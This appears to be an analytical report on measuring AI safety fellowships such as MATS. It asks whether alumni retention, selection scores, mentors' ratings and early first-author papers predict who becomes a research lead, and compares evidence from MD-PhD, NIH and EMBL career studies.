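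### Who counts as being in AI safety?

Even with data on every alumnus, the retention rate would depend on which jobs count. The 78% in MATS's 2024 survey combines the 49% who had a job or internship in alignment or control with the 29% who did alignment research independently. (Control is the study of how to use a model safely even if it might be working against its users.) Counting only the first group lowers retention to 49%. This leaves out some productive independent researchers, but others in the second group were probably between jobs.

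Retention in a smaller group also depends on what counts as staying in the field. MATS followed up the fellows of its spring 2024 extension within five months and found 61% working full-time on AI safety, 22% doing some work related to it, and 17% who had not found a job by December 2024. Retention was therefore 61% if only full-time work counts, or 83% if any related work does. Among the same fellows, 33% were doing independent research, 22% were studying for a PhD and only 6% worked at a technical safety organisation. The percentages fit a group of 18, in which 6% is one person.

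The most disputed cases are alumni who work at the companies building advanced AI. MATS said that respondents on safety teams at these companies generally chose "alignment/control" in the 2024 survey, and that some also chose "capabilities" (making models more powerful). So MATS counts these teams as part of the field. In its 2025 announcement, MATS said that more than 200 alumni worked on safety or security at places including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

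There are good reasons to count people on safety teams at AI companies as staying in the field. Many MATS mentors work on these teams, and a person who chooses a team's questions and directs its members is a research lead by most definitions, so excluding them would leave out some of the leads a funder hopes to see. The objection is that their employers build the systems that create the risk, and that research into making a model follow instructions also makes it a better product. A funder who holds this view will think a retention rate of 80% overstates what the program has achieved.

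Programs can leave this argument to funders by reporting safety teams at AI companies on one line and other jobs at those companies on another, so that each funder can add or subtract them. The second count needs care because the numbers are small. MATS first reported that 7% of respondents to the 2024 survey worked on capabilities, then corrected this to 1.4%, which is one person. Some of the people first counted had not finished the program in time to be in the survey's scope, and others had answered late. Including two late answers would have made the share 3 in 74, or 4.1%.

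MATS has also widened what it counts as the field. In 2024 it counted people who worked on alignment, and in later announcements it counted people in "AI safety/security". It has since added a biosecurity track. These changes are reasonable, but they mean that 78% in 2024 and 75% in 2026 don't measure the same thing. When a program widens its definition, its retention rate can stay steady while more of its alumni leave the work it originally trained them for.

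### What a second fellowship means

People who do one fellowship after another also count as staying. Clay found that 21.5% of the alumni in his dataset had done at least one other fellowship. The table shows the six largest programs. The figures for all nine add up to more than 647 people, presumably because some alumni appear under two programs.

| Fellowship | Alumni found | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
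|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |

For some people a second fellowship is a step up. ERA fellows were about twice as likely to do another fellowship afterwards as to have done one before, while the reverse was true for MATS fellows. ERA therefore seems to be an earlier step than MATS. The true shares of fellows who did more than one fellowship are probably higher, since Clay notes that people are less likely to list junior programs on LinkedIn.

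A second fellowship can also mean that nobody offered the person a job. Clay thought it inefficient that more than 10% of alumni did another program. One reader compared this to undergraduates doing several internships before graduating, and another wondered how many people return mainly for the money and would be better off with a grant. Clay's data don't distinguish these cases, because profiles show where people went but not what other options they had.

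A second fellowship is usually another few months of work under somebody else's supervision, so it shows commitment to the field but very little about leading. MATS offers a 12-week fellowship and an extension of up to 12 months, and in August 2026 it announced a Residency of 6 to 24 months for experienced researchers. The groups it invites to apply for the Residency include its own alumni who are temporarily unable to join a frontier lab. Somebody who took all three in full would spend more than three years in the field, and count as retained throughout, without any other employer having hired them.

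The Residency's Incubation track accepts only people who are founding a new research agenda or an organisation to pursue one. A place on that track is much better evidence of leadership than a second junior fellowship, but both would count the same in a retention rate. Programs could avoid this by reporting alumni who are still in fellowships separately from those who have jobs.

### One in eight

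Suppose a program has 100 alumni, of whom 80 stay in AI safety and 10 eventually become research leads. Retention is most informative if all 10 leads are among the 80 who stay. Even then, 12.5% of those who stay become leads, compared with 10% of all alumni, so learning that a fellow is still in the field raises a funder's estimate that they will become a lead by only 2.5 percentage points.

Learning that a fellow has left the field lowers their estimated chance of becoming a lead from 10% to zero, while learning that they stayed raises it only to 12.5%. Only 20 fellows left, so a funder who rules them out still has 80 candidates for 10 places. Ranking people by retention gives an AUC of 0.61 in this example, because all 10 leads stayed but so did 70 of the other 90 fellows.

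The share of leads among those who stay is at most the base rate divided by the retention rate. With a 10% base rate, that maximum is 10.5% for a program that retains 95% of its alumni and 20% for one that retains 50%. Staying is stronger evidence that someone will become a lead when many people leave the field, as they leave academia after a postdoc. It is very weak evidence in AI safety, where programs report that 70% to 90% of their alumni stay.

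People who leave the field can also return. Someone might spend three years at an ordinary software company and come back as a better manager. If one of the 10 leads took that route, then 9 of the 80 people who stayed would become leads (11.3%), and 1 of the 20 who left (5%). People who left would then be a little less than half as likely to become leads as those who stayed, instead of having no chance.

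The same arithmetic limits comparisons between programs. Two fellowships could each retain 80% of their alumni, while one produces 2 leads per 100 alumni and the other produces 15. Retention rates also vary by chance. If the true rate is 80%, a cohort of 60 will often have a rate anywhere from 70% to 90%. That range includes both Talos's 70% and LASR's 90%, and the two programs also prepare people for different jobs.

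A high retention rate also doesn't show that the program caused people to stay. In the 2024 survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway, so MATS may be measuring how well it selects people and presenting that as the program's effect. Kidd wrote in the same discussion that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers faster, and doesn't claim that each of them would otherwise have stayed out. That is a fair aim, but a retention rate can't measure it. Comparing the dates of participants' first jobs with those of similar applicants who didn't get in would.

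### What retention is good for

People still have to stay in the field to become leads, and programs can observe early whether they do. Those who leave usually do so long before anyone could tell whether they would have become leads, and programs can find most of them without a survey. A funder who waits for leads to appear will learn years too late that a program was losing people.

If retention in a cohort of 60 fell from 80% to 50%, the number who stayed would drop from 48 to 30. If one in eight of those who stayed became a lead, the program could expect about 4 leads instead of 6. Even after ten years, no funder could confidently tell that difference from luck. The drop in retention would be visible a year after the program, and it is much too large to be luck.

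Retention is more useful as a warning sign than as a sign of success. When retention falls, the field loses possible leads. A rise from 80% to 95% adds people who would otherwise have left, and they are probably less likely to become leads than those who would have stayed anyway. A program can also raise its retention rate just by offering longer extensions. So a funder should worry about a low rate but not pay much for a high one.

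The alarm would be reliable only if programs counted all alumni, including those who don't answer, at fixed times after their funding ends. Clay lists retention after one, two and three years among the things his dataset could be used to measure. Some programs are moving this way. After Thomas-Walters published her audit, ML4Good released an impact assessment that reported a response rate and tried to extrapolate to people who hadn't responded.

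Who leaves also matters. If 12 of 60 people leave, retention is 80% whether they were the weakest researchers in the cohort or included the three whom their mentors thought most likely to run a group. The program has lost little in the first case and a great deal in the second. A program that keeps its selection scores and mentors' ratings, as MATS does, can check which happened, provided that the scores and ratings are informative.

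## Do selection scores and mentors' ratings predict later success?

A funder can have selection scores before a fellowship starts and mentors' ratings soon after it ends, years before anyone knows who will become a research lead. MATS has collected both for several cohorts. The most detailed public account of what they predict is *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a website with 31 analyses of the sixth to tenth programs. It includes the unsigned page on the 2025 alumni survey and matches applications with mentors' ratings and a list of alumni publications.

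The website is dated 10 May 2026 and names no author, and MATS does not appear to have publicly confirmed the findings. The site appears to be partly machine-generated. For example, a note about a faulty application form ends with "Saved to project memory", which reads like an AI assistant's working notes. As on the survey page, the written conclusions sometimes contradict the tables. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* states that the share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree has grown, but its table shows the share falling from 44% to 35%.

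The figures below therefore come from the tables, which may contain errors that nobody outside MATS can check. The samples are also small, mostly between 55 and 100 fellows per cohort.

| | Seventh program | Eighth program | Ninth program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding score as a predictor of admission (AUC) | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Coding score and mentors' ratings (correlation) | −0.11 | −0.18 | +0.02 |
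| Variance in ratings explained by application features | 8% | 34% | 26% |
| Research-plan score and mentors' ratings (correlation) | +0.23 | +0.11 | +0.06 |
| Research-plan score and later publication (correlation) | +0.08 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

### The coding test

Applicants to these three programs took the same commercial coding test, CodeSignal. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* shows that those with higher scores were more likely to get in. This is partly because MATS used the score when choosing fellows.

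Among the fellows MATS admitted, coding scores had almost no relation to mentors' ratings. Each cohort's correlation is based on 57 to 71 people and could be off by about 0.25 in either direction. Pooling the three cohorts gives a correlation of about −0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.23 to +0.05. A weak positive link is still possible, but the coding score can't have been a good guide to how mentors would rate these fellows.

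### The rest of the application

*What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* adds education and counts of the skills on each résumé. From the eighth program on, it also includes reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation. Together these features explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in mentors' ratings in the three cohorts. The paper's text reports less than 25%, which is wrong for two of them.

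Even the table's percentages overstate how much the features explain, because a model with many features and few people will fit some of the variation by luck. On average, *k* random features would explain *k*/(*n* − 1) of the variance among *n* people. The model seems to have used five features for the seventh program and nine each for the eighth and ninth, so luck alone would explain about 9%, 14% and 17%, respectively. The seventh program's features did no better than that. The standard correction for luck leaves about 23% for the eighth program and 12% for the ninth.

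Much of what remains probably came from the human reviewers. In *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, their four scores alone explained 16% of the variance in one cohort and 18% in another. Automated counts of résumé skills explained 5% and 6%, barely more than chance. After the same correction, the reviewers' scores had a correlation of about 0.35 with mentors' ratings. A careful reader of applications could therefore tell something about how a fellow would do, but not much.

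Mentors ranked 19.6% of summer 2026 applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of the others, according to *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*. The difference was small among fellows in the ninth program, where those with such a referee had an average rating of 7.65 out of 10 and the others averaged 7.31. *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that knowing the type of referee did not improve predictions based on the reviewers' scores. A funder would learn more from what a referee wrote than from where the referee worked, which is all these comparisons cover.

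### What a mentor's rating measures

Mentors rated fellows on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* combines these ratings into the single score that captures the most variation across all four. In four cohorts, that score captured between 60% and 69% of the variation. It would capture about 25% if the four ratings were unrelated, and 100% if every mentor gave each fellow the same mark on all four.

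According to the website, this is due to a halo effect, meaning that a mentor's overall impression of a fellow influences every rating. Alternatively, fellows who are good at one of these things may tend to be good at the others. Either way, the four ratings give a funder much less information than four independent ratings would.

None of the four qualities covers choosing questions, raising money or directing other people, so a fellow who carried out a mentor's idea very well could get the same top marks as one who came up with their own idea.

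Ratings are also hard to compare between fellows. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors per cohort, so many mentors rate only one or two people, and a 7 from a strict mentor may mean more than an 8 from a generous one. The ratings also vary little. In *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, the middle half of each cohort's ratings spans 1.2 to 1.7 points on a ten-point scale.

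The same problem affects comparisons between cohorts. The average rating was between 7.2 and 7.5 in all four cohorts, but the share of fellows rated 8 or higher rose from 25% in the eighth program to 40% in the ninth. The ninth program may have had better fellows or more generous mentors, and the ratings can't show which.

### Research plans and publications

Fellows write a research plan during the program, and reviewers score it. In *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, named after MATS's abbreviations for the plans, these scores had almost no correlation with whether a fellow later published. The text describes the correlations with publications as "generally positive", although those for the eighth program are slightly negative. One might expect the scores to be more useful than mentors' ratings for finding leads, because writing a plan is closer to choosing a question than anything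 the mentors rate.

Publication may be a poor test of a plan, because a fellow can write an excellent plan, drop it and publish on the mentor's project instead. The ninth-program fellows had also had little time to publish. These results give a funder no reason to rely on the scores, though they don't show that the plans were worthless.

The publication data come from a tracker with 584 entries, described in *Do application features predict post-program publications?*. Of the 295 people in it whose latest program was the fifth to the eighth, 203 (69%) had at least one publication. Only 12 of the 87 ninth-program fellows (14%) did, after about six months by the website's estimate. In the tracker, 76% of the fellows in the spring 2024 extension had a publication, which is close to MATS's own report that 75% had published in some form.

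Across the fifth to eighth programs, 75% of fellows who stayed on for an extension had a publication, compared with 59% of those who left after the main program. This could be because programs extend the more promising fellows, or because an extension gives people more time to finish a paper.

The website also reports that application features predicted publication, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78. These figures are in-sample, meaning the model was tested on the same people it was fitted to. The four groups had 42, 26, 21 and 87 people, and the model used five features for the first two groups and nine for the others. Random numbers in place of these features would produce in-sample AUCs of roughly 0.7 to 0.9, so the reported AUCs are no evidence that application features can predict which fellows in the next cohort will publish.

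### Admission to MD-PhD programs

Medical schools have followed their graduates for much longer. American MD-PhD programs, in which students earn a medical degree and a doctorate in about eight years, hope to produce leaders in medical research. *Admissions to MD-PhD programs* (Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the information in applications could predict how students turned out.

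Brass and colleagues studied two groups. The first was a national group of 4,659 graduates of 80 programs who had finished their postgraduate training and answered a survey in 2015. The data on them covered college grades, admission test scores, the length of any gap between college and the program, and some personal characteristics. The second group was 593 students from two schools, 70 of whom had withdrawn. For these students, the data also included the admissions committee's overall score and a record of doctoral publications.

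Brass and colleagues fitted their models to 70% of the people and tested them on the other 30%, and repeated this 20 times with different splits. This avoids testing a model on the same people it was fitted to. They considered prediction acceptable if the AUC was at least 0.70.

No combination of application data predicted which graduates would spend at least half their time on research, or which would work somewhere suited to research, such as a university or drug company. Grades and test scores didn't predict these outcomes even when only the top and bottom fifths were compared. In the two-school group, the committee's scores didn't predict who would withdraw. Where graduates ended up working was still unpredictable after adding the number of doctoral papers, first-author papers and the standing of the journals, though only 255 people had finished their training and could be included.

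Average test scores and gap lengths did differ between graduates who worked in research settings and those who didn't. But the two groups overlapped so much that the difference was useless for predicting what any one person would do.

This study's outcome measure is also closer to retention than to leadership. About 80% of the national group worked in a setting that counted as a success, and some of them may never have run a group. An earlier study at Vanderbilt University, *Validity of the Medical College Admission Test for predicting MD–PhD student outcomes*, looked at graduates' first independent position after training, and the admission test was not an effective predictor of that either.

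### Is range restriction the explanation?

MATS and the medical schools could observe only the people they had admitted, so range restriction could instead explain the weak results in both cases.

For summer 2026, MATS combined several automated ratings of each application into one score. The score predicted which applicants mentors would rank, with an AUC of 0.82 among all applicants and 0.68 among those who reached the final stage. Later, 87 of the finalists completed a five-hour engineering test for a research group that Anthropic and OpenAI run jointly. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of only 0.05 between the combined score and the test results, but these 87 people had already passed several rounds of selection.

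Selection can also hide a useful score if a program admits weak coders only when they are unusually good at other things, because those strengths can offset their weak coding. Suppose MATS admits the top 12% of applicants on its overall judgement, and that both coding scores and later performance correlate at 0.5 with that judgement. A coding score that correlates at 0.2 with performance among all applicants would then have a correlation of about zero among the fellows. Under these assumptions, the coding score would also predict admission with an AUC of about 0.77, close to what MATS saw.

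Consistent with this account, fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower ratings for mission alignment in all three cohorts (correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). We would expect this if MATS had accepted less committed applicants when they were strong coders, and weaker coders when they were very committed.

Range restriction is a less convincing explanation for the national MD-PhD results. About 1,800 people apply to these programs each year and about 700 enter, whereas MATS made about 120 offers to 2,200 applicants. College grades in the national group ranged from 2.09 to 4.00, so plenty of variation remained. Range restriction is a more plausible explanation for the results on the committee's overall scores, and Brass and colleagues suggest that the range among accepted students may have been too narrow.

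Higher scores may also stop mattering above some threshold. Brass and colleagues report that 97% of medical students with very high grades and test scores graduate within five years, compared with 93% of those with much lower ones. In the MATS data, mentors almost never ranked finalists in the lowest deciles of combined score. A score could therefore be useful for screening out applicants who would struggle but poor at ranking the rest.

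Among fellows, selection scores have predicted little, so they are of little use to a funder deciding who should get an extension or a grant. Range restriction is still a good defence of using the scores to admit people.

### What employers trust

Employers view personal judgements more favourably. In the 23 interviews that MATS held in late 2025, mostly about technical work, having worked with the candidate, or a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, counted most in hiring, ahead of credentials, job interviews and even publications. The interviewees gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

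This doesn't necessarily conflict with the weak results for ratings. A senior researcher who has supervised thirty people can write that a candidate is among the best three of them, and a hiring manager who knows how generous the referee usually is can allow for that. A 7 in a database from a mentor with one fellow comes without that comparison or that knowledge of the rater. Employers wanted each fellow to leave with a standard evaluation covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. Taste and independence are much closer to a lead's work than the four qualities in the MATS ratings.

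Still, employers' trust in references doesn't show that references are accurate, because employers see how the people they hired turned out but seldom learn what became of those they rejected. People who select candidates can also be wrong about what predicts success. In a survey cited by Brass and colleagues, 57% of MD-PhD program directors thought a gap between college and the program definitely or probably predicted long-term commitment to research, but the data showed that it did not.

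*Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* argues that interviews, first impressions from senior researchers and work trials are all unreliable signals. OpenAI twice rejected its author's internship applications without an interview, and reviewers panned an early draft of the author's first paper. The author later worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and describes other researchers with similar histories. These are stories about people who succeeded, so they show that an early negative judgement can be wrong, but not how often.

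References may also help cause the success they predict. In the 2025 survey, 21 of 106 MATS alumni said a mentor's reference was one of the ways the program had helped them. If employers give the best positions to people with strong references, those people will be more likely to become leads even if the mentors were guessing.

The interviewees complained that three months is often too short to reveal independence, and the same problem affects mentors' references. If the mentor makes the important decisions, a fellow with poor judgement can produce the same results as one with excellent judgement. Some organisations wanted to watch candidates for longer in realistic conditions. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many people but would test whether somebody suits a particular job. A mentor's opinion at the end of a 6- to 12-month extension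 is probably more useful to a funder than one from week twelve.

MATS gave about 400 finalists for summer 2026 a test meant to measure research taste directly. In *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, adding the first part of the test raised the AUC for predicting mentors' rankings from 0.63 to 0.68, though the interval for the improvement just includes zero. The website has no mentor ratings for that cohort, so whether the test predicts anything about the fellows' research is unknown.

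### Linking ratings to leadership

Researchers can publish papers and earn good ratings without leading research. None of these studies compares mentors' ratings with who went on to lead research, so it is unknown whether the ratings predict leadership.

The website lists ratings for 370 fellows in the sixth to ninth programs, enough for a useful study. Before looking at any ratings, MATS would write down a definition of a research lead, such as someone who has chosen a project's questions, obtained its funding or staff, and directed at least two other people on it. Someone who had not seen the ratings would then check every fellow's career at the same intervals after the program, such as three and five years, including fellows who had left the field or didn't answer emails.

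How well a study can test the ratings depends heavily on the number of fellows. If 10% of fellows become leads and the ratings predict this with an AUC of 0.65, a study of 370 fellows would have a 95% interval of about 0.55 to 0.75, which excludes the 0.5 expected from guessing. With a single cohort of 95, the interval would be about 0.46 to 0.84, and the study would probably be inconclusive.

Two additions would make the results easier to interpret. Mentors could compare each fellow with everyone they have supervised, which would reduce the effect of some mentors rating more strictly than others, and estimate the fellow's chance of leading a group within five years. MATS could also follow up rejected applicants. It received 4,812 completed applications for these four programs, and the applicants' selection scores cover a much wider range than the fellows' scores. The analysis would have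 to treat fellows and rejected applicants separately, because the fellowship itself may change a person's prospects.

A five-year result for the sixth program would not arrive until about 2029, but MATS could do a smaller test now. In winter 2023–24, MATS asked mentors what their 56 fellows could achieve. The mentors thought that 77% could write a first-author paper for a top conference and that 16%, about nine people, could found a research organisation. The publication tracker lists 51 people whose latest program was that one or its extension, and 33 of them (65%) have a publication of any kind. The mentors may have been too optimistic, but they were judging what fellows could do rather than what they would do, and the tracker may miss some papers. MATS could check whether the nine fellows whom mentors thought could found an organisation have started anything, and whether they did so more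 often than the other 47.

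## Do first-author papers predict who will lead?

MATS has not yet checked whether its mentors' ratings predict who becomes a lead, but life science researchers have done this kind of check with publication records. In the life sciences, the first author usually did most of the work and the last author usually heads the group, so moving from first to last author roughly corresponds to moving from trainee to lead.

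In nearly all of these studies, people with more first-author papers became leads more often. The link is moderate, though, and the largest figures come from studies whose design inflates them.

### Becoming a last author

David van Dijk, Ohad Manor and Lucas Carey published the best-known forecast in *Current Biology* in June 2014. According to the publisher's press release, *Success for scientists in the academic job market is highly predictable* (2014), they collected the publication records of more than 25,000 scientists and trained a model to predict who would move from first author to last. The strongest predictors were the number of papers, the impact factor of the journals (roughly, how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles), and the number of papers cited more than is usual for their journal. The researchers concluded that the first few years of a publication record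 largely predict who becomes a principal investigator (PI), the head of a research group.

Vence, in *Can Publication Records Predict Future PIs?*, reports an AUC of 0.83 for the model and 0.38 for predicting how long the move takes. An AUC of 0.38 would be worse than guessing, so that number is probably some other statistic. von Bartheld, Houmanfar and Candido (2015), in *Prediction of junior faculty success in biomedical research*, quote lower figures from the same work, 0.62 for the best single measure and 0.74 for all 37 measures combined. It is unclear how these fit with 0.83.

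The model predicted whether a scientist would become a PI, defined as someone who had published at least three last-author papers, a definition quoted in Engler and Husemann (2014), *Data constraints, bias and the (mis-)use of scientometrics for predicting academic success*. The NeuroDojo blog post *Glam sticks* (2014) objected that van Dijk and his colleagues had promised to predict success on the academic job market but had measured neither jobs nor grants. This is less of a problem for a funder of fellowships, because a last author in the life sciences has usually directed someone else's work, which is part of a lead's job. But the definition misses anyone who runs a group that publishes little.

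Engler and Husemann objected mainly to the data, which came from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature that covers some parts of biology badly. They checked the top 10% of journals in six fields. In biodiversity conservation, PubMed had never indexed 75% of these journals and covered the other 25% only in part. In evolutionary biology, it had never indexed 20% and covered 40% only in part. When Engler and Husemann tried the online version of the model on themselves, it found only about 20% of their papers.

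Missing papers can make a forecast look better than it is. Suppose a microbiologist and an ecologist each write four papers as trainees and four more as last author after starting their own groups. PubMed lists all of the microbiologist's papers but only half of the ecologist's. If researchers count as PIs once they have three last-author papers, the data will show a microbiologist with four early papers who became a PI and an ecologist with two who didn't. A model trained on such pairs will link early papers to leadership, although both researchers wrote the same number of papers and both went on to lead groups.

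Engler and Husemann suspected that something like this explains why future PIs in the data were already publishing more in their first year. They also said the difference could be real, since future PIs may start out in better laboratories. They didn't rerun the model on complete records, so we don't know how much of the 0.83 would remain. PubMed covers medicine and microbiology much better, so the forecast is probably less distorted in those fields.

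### Winning a major grant

Michelson (2022), in *Association of publication record and independent NIH funding*, followed the recipients of 6,744 career development awards that began between 2000 and 2015. By the end of 2020, 58.5% had won a research project grant, a category that ranges from small exploratory grants to the R01, and 46.7% had won an R01.

Michelson counted the papers linked to each award and sorted them by the awardee's place in the author list. The table gives hazard ratios for winning a project grant, compared with awardees who had no papers of that kind. Each ratio is adjusted for the other two kinds of paper, the impact factor of the journals, the type of award and the institution. The bottom row is a separate calculation from Michelson's published counts. It shows how well each count predicts a grant on its own, treating everyone without a grant by 2020 as a failure.

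| Papers linked to the award | As first author | As last author | As middle author |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1–4 | 1.22 | 1.99 | 1.04 |
| 5–9 | 1.59 | 2.72 | 1.06 |
| 10–24 | 1.78 | 3.17 | 0.99 |
| 25 or more | 2.40 | 3.12 | 0.94 |
| AUC of the count alone | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Michelson found no link between middle authorship and winning a grant after taking the other papers into account. Taken alone, though, a count of middle-author papers separates winners from the rest almost as well as a count of first-author papers, because people who write many papers of one kind tend to write many of the others. Total counts seem to work similarly. *Dynamics of co-authorship and productivity across different fields of scientific research* compared 135 PIs with 265 other authors in medicine and related fields. It found no significant link between total number of papers and being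 a PI in a model that also included the h-index, which combines papers and citations.

Michelson found that 23% of the 687 awardees with no first- or last-author papers later won a project grant, compared with 83% of the 1,554 with ten or more. These two groups make up only a third of the awardees. Among the other 4,503, who had between one and nine such papers, about 55% won a grant, close to the rate for all awardees. So for most awardees, the number of such papers hardly changes the forecast.

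These papers may not all have come before the grant, either. The abstract gives the median wait for a project grant as 5.6 years, but the body of the article gives 5.6 years for an R01 and 5.0 for any project grant. A quarter of the winners had their grant within 3.5 years, while most career awards last five. If Michelson measured the wait from the start of the award, many people won the later grant before the award ended.

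Michelson doesn't mention excluding papers published after the later grant. Somebody who won a grant in year three could have used it to hire two students and published with them as last author in year five, still crediting the career award. The grant would then have produced the papers that seem to predict it, which could explain part of the strong result for last authorship. There may also be a bias the other way, since people who win early might stop crediting the old award and so have fewer papers counted. Michelson could settle this by counting only papers from the first two years of each award, then looking at who won a grant after that.

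### Getting a group of one's own

Tregellas, Smucny and colleagues (2018) largely avoided the problem of timing in *Predicting academic career outcomes by predoctoral publication record*. They counted only papers published up to a year after a student graduated, and left out anyone who had graduated less than two years before the study. Their sample was 363 people with biomedical doctorates from the University of Colorado's medical campus. Forty of them (11%) had become faculty at a university that grants PhDs, close to the 10% base rate in the earlier examples about fellows.

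The future faculty published an average of 2.25 first-author papers as students, compared with 1.63 for the others. That gap corresponds to an AUC of about 0.65 if the counts follow bell curves. Papers on which the student was not first author made no difference.

Tregellas and colleagues also tested how much first-author papers improve predictions based on facts that anybody can look up. A model that used only sex and time since graduation flagged 30 of the 40 faculty and about 100 people who weren't faculty, so 23% of the people it flagged were faculty. Adding the number of first-author papers reduced the non-faculty flagged to about 87, which raised the share to 26%, but the model still flagged 30 of the 40 faculty.

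Time since graduation was a better predictor than first-author papers. The difference in time since graduation between the two groups corresponds to an AUC of about 0.75, presumably because the recent graduates had not had time to become faculty. Funders who compare former fellows from different years will have the same problem, so they should compare people the same number of years after their program.

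The strongest result comes from the smallest sample, 40 junior faculty whom the University of Nevada, Reno had proposed as project leaders in NIH-funded mentoring centers. Von Bartheld and colleagues counted them as successful if they had outside funding and published an average of at least one last-author paper a year. Of the faculty with seven or more first-author papers in the preceding ten years, 13 of 14 succeeded, compared with 1 of 24 with six or fewer.

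There are several reasons to distrust this result. Von Bartheld and colleagues chose the cut-off of six using the same 40 people they then tested it on, and in a group that small, a cut-off can easily fit by luck. The two groups add up to 38, not 40, which may be a mistake. Part of the outcome is a count of papers. The study also used ten years of publications, far more than a funder can see a few months after a fellowship.

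Their data also bear on whether a program adds leads. The university won funding for only some of its proposed centers, so about half of the 40 got the mentoring and research money. Of those, 47% succeeded, compared with 15% of the rest, and von Bartheld and colleagues credit the centers with tripling the success rate. But they also apply the cut-off to the papers people had published before the centers began. This forecasts 12 successes in the funded teams and 2 in the unfunded ones, close to the actual 11 and 3. These figures suggest that the funded teams were already much stronger and that the program may have added very little. The cut-off came from the same data, so the forecast may already include some of the program's real effect. Still, comparing only the two success rates would hide the teams' different starting points.

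The best parallel to a fellowship comes from a study by the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) of its own alumni. In *The changing career paths of PhDs and postdocs trained at EMBL*, Lu, Velten and colleagues (2023) searched online for 2,284 people who had finished a PhD or a postdoc (a temporary research job after the doctorate) there between 1997 and 2020, and identified the current jobs of 89%. They counted 636 people (27.8% of the 2,284) as PIs, meaning that they led an academic team with scientific and financial independence, which is close to this report's definition of a research lead.

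Postdocs with one first-author paper from their time at EMBL became PIs at 3.2 times the rate of those with none (95% interval 2.2 to 4.7). For those with two or more, the ratio was 6.6 (4.7 to 9.3). These effects are large, but they don't separate people very well. Lu and colleagues measured this with the C-index, the chance that a model correctly orders two people by who becomes a PI first, which uses the same scale as the AUC. On people the models had not been fitted to, all of a person's publication statistics together gave 0.69, and adding all the other variables raised it only to 0.70.

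The combined publication statistics of everyone who had trained in the same group, including the person in question, gave 0.61. So some of a paper's predictive value may come from the laboratory rather than the researcher. The same could happen in a fellowship, where some mentors reliably get their fellows onto papers and also have the contacts to find them positions afterwards.

Suppose a funder ranks 100 fellows by publication record with an AUC of 0.69, and 10 of the 100 will become leads. If the scores of future leads and of the other fellows each follow a bell curve, the top 25 will include about 5 of the 10 leads. The chance of leading is then about 19% in the top 25 and 7% among the other 75. That difference could decide who gets an extension when there are few places, but the funder would pass over about half of the future leads.

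### Papers from the doctorate and papers after it

When a researcher publishes a paper may matter as much as whether they publish one. *Where postdoctoral journeys lead* (Duan, Memon and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in January 2025) followed 45,572 people from all disciplines who had done a postdoc and then either joined a faculty or left academia. It matched a publication database with online CVs (LinkedIn profiles, according to *The secret to academic success?* in Physics World). Overall, 41% left academia.

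Duan and colleagues defined a hit paper as one among the 5% most cited in its discipline at the end of any year before the person's first faculty job. According to Times Higher Education's *Postdoc publications ‘more important for career than PhD success’* (2025), 66% or 67% of people with a hit paper as a postdoc stayed in academia, depending on whether they had also had one during the PhD. The figure was 59% for those without one as a postdoc. A hit paper from the PhD alone made no difference.

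Since 59% of the whole sample stayed too, only a small minority of postdocs can have had a hit paper, and not having one is very weak evidence about the rest. Duan and colleagues also measure retention rather than leadership, although everyone who stayed had a faculty post. They do not report results for first authors separately.

Range restriction is one likely reason that early papers mattered in Colorado but not here. Duan and colleagues studied only people who had already won a postdoc, and supervisors had probably used PhD papers to choose them. Tregellas and colleagues started with everyone who graduated. If this is right, a paper helps someone reach the next step and then loses most of its value, because competitors for the step after that also have papers. Duan and colleagues did find that a hit from the PhD mattered among those who became faculty. People with a hit only in the PhD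 had about the same citation success a few years into the job as people with a hit only in the postdoc, and people with hits in both periods did better.

A fellowship paper comes earlier than nearly all of these. Many fellows have not started a PhD, and a sign that becomes less predictive within one career step may be weak evidence about a position two or three steps away.

### Totals that predict themselves

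Some forecasts of scientific careers look accurate for a purely arithmetical reason. In *On the Predictability of Future Impact in Science*, Penner, Pan and colleagues (2013) used 762 careers in physics, biology and mathematics to examine a model by Acuna and colleagues that predicts a scientist's future h-index. Someone with an h-index of 10 has ten papers with at least ten citations each. The model uses the current h-index, the number of papers, the number of different journals, the number of papers in top journals and the years since the first publication. When Penner and colleagues pooled scientists at all career stages, the model explained about 75% of the variation in the h-index of prominent physicists and biologists 15 years later.

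The h-index can never fall, and Penner and colleagues showed that this alone makes it look predictable. If equally skilled people each roll a die once a year and keep a running total, someone who is ahead after ten years will probably still be ahead after fifteen, because the later total includes the earlier one.

More exactly, suppose that a researcher's h-index grows each year by a random amount with variance σ², independent of every other year. After *t* years its variance is *t*σ². After another Δ*t* years the variance is (*t* + Δ*t*)σ². The two totals share only the first *t* years, so their covariance is *t*σ². The correlation between them is therefore

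*t*σ² / √(*t*σ² × (*t* + Δ*t*)σ²) = √(*t* / (*t* + Δ*t*))

Even if careers were pure luck, the earlier total would statistically account for *t* / (*t* + Δ*t*) of the variation in the later total, which is the square of the correlation between them.

| Years since first paper | Share explained 5 years ahead | Share explained 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38% | 23% |
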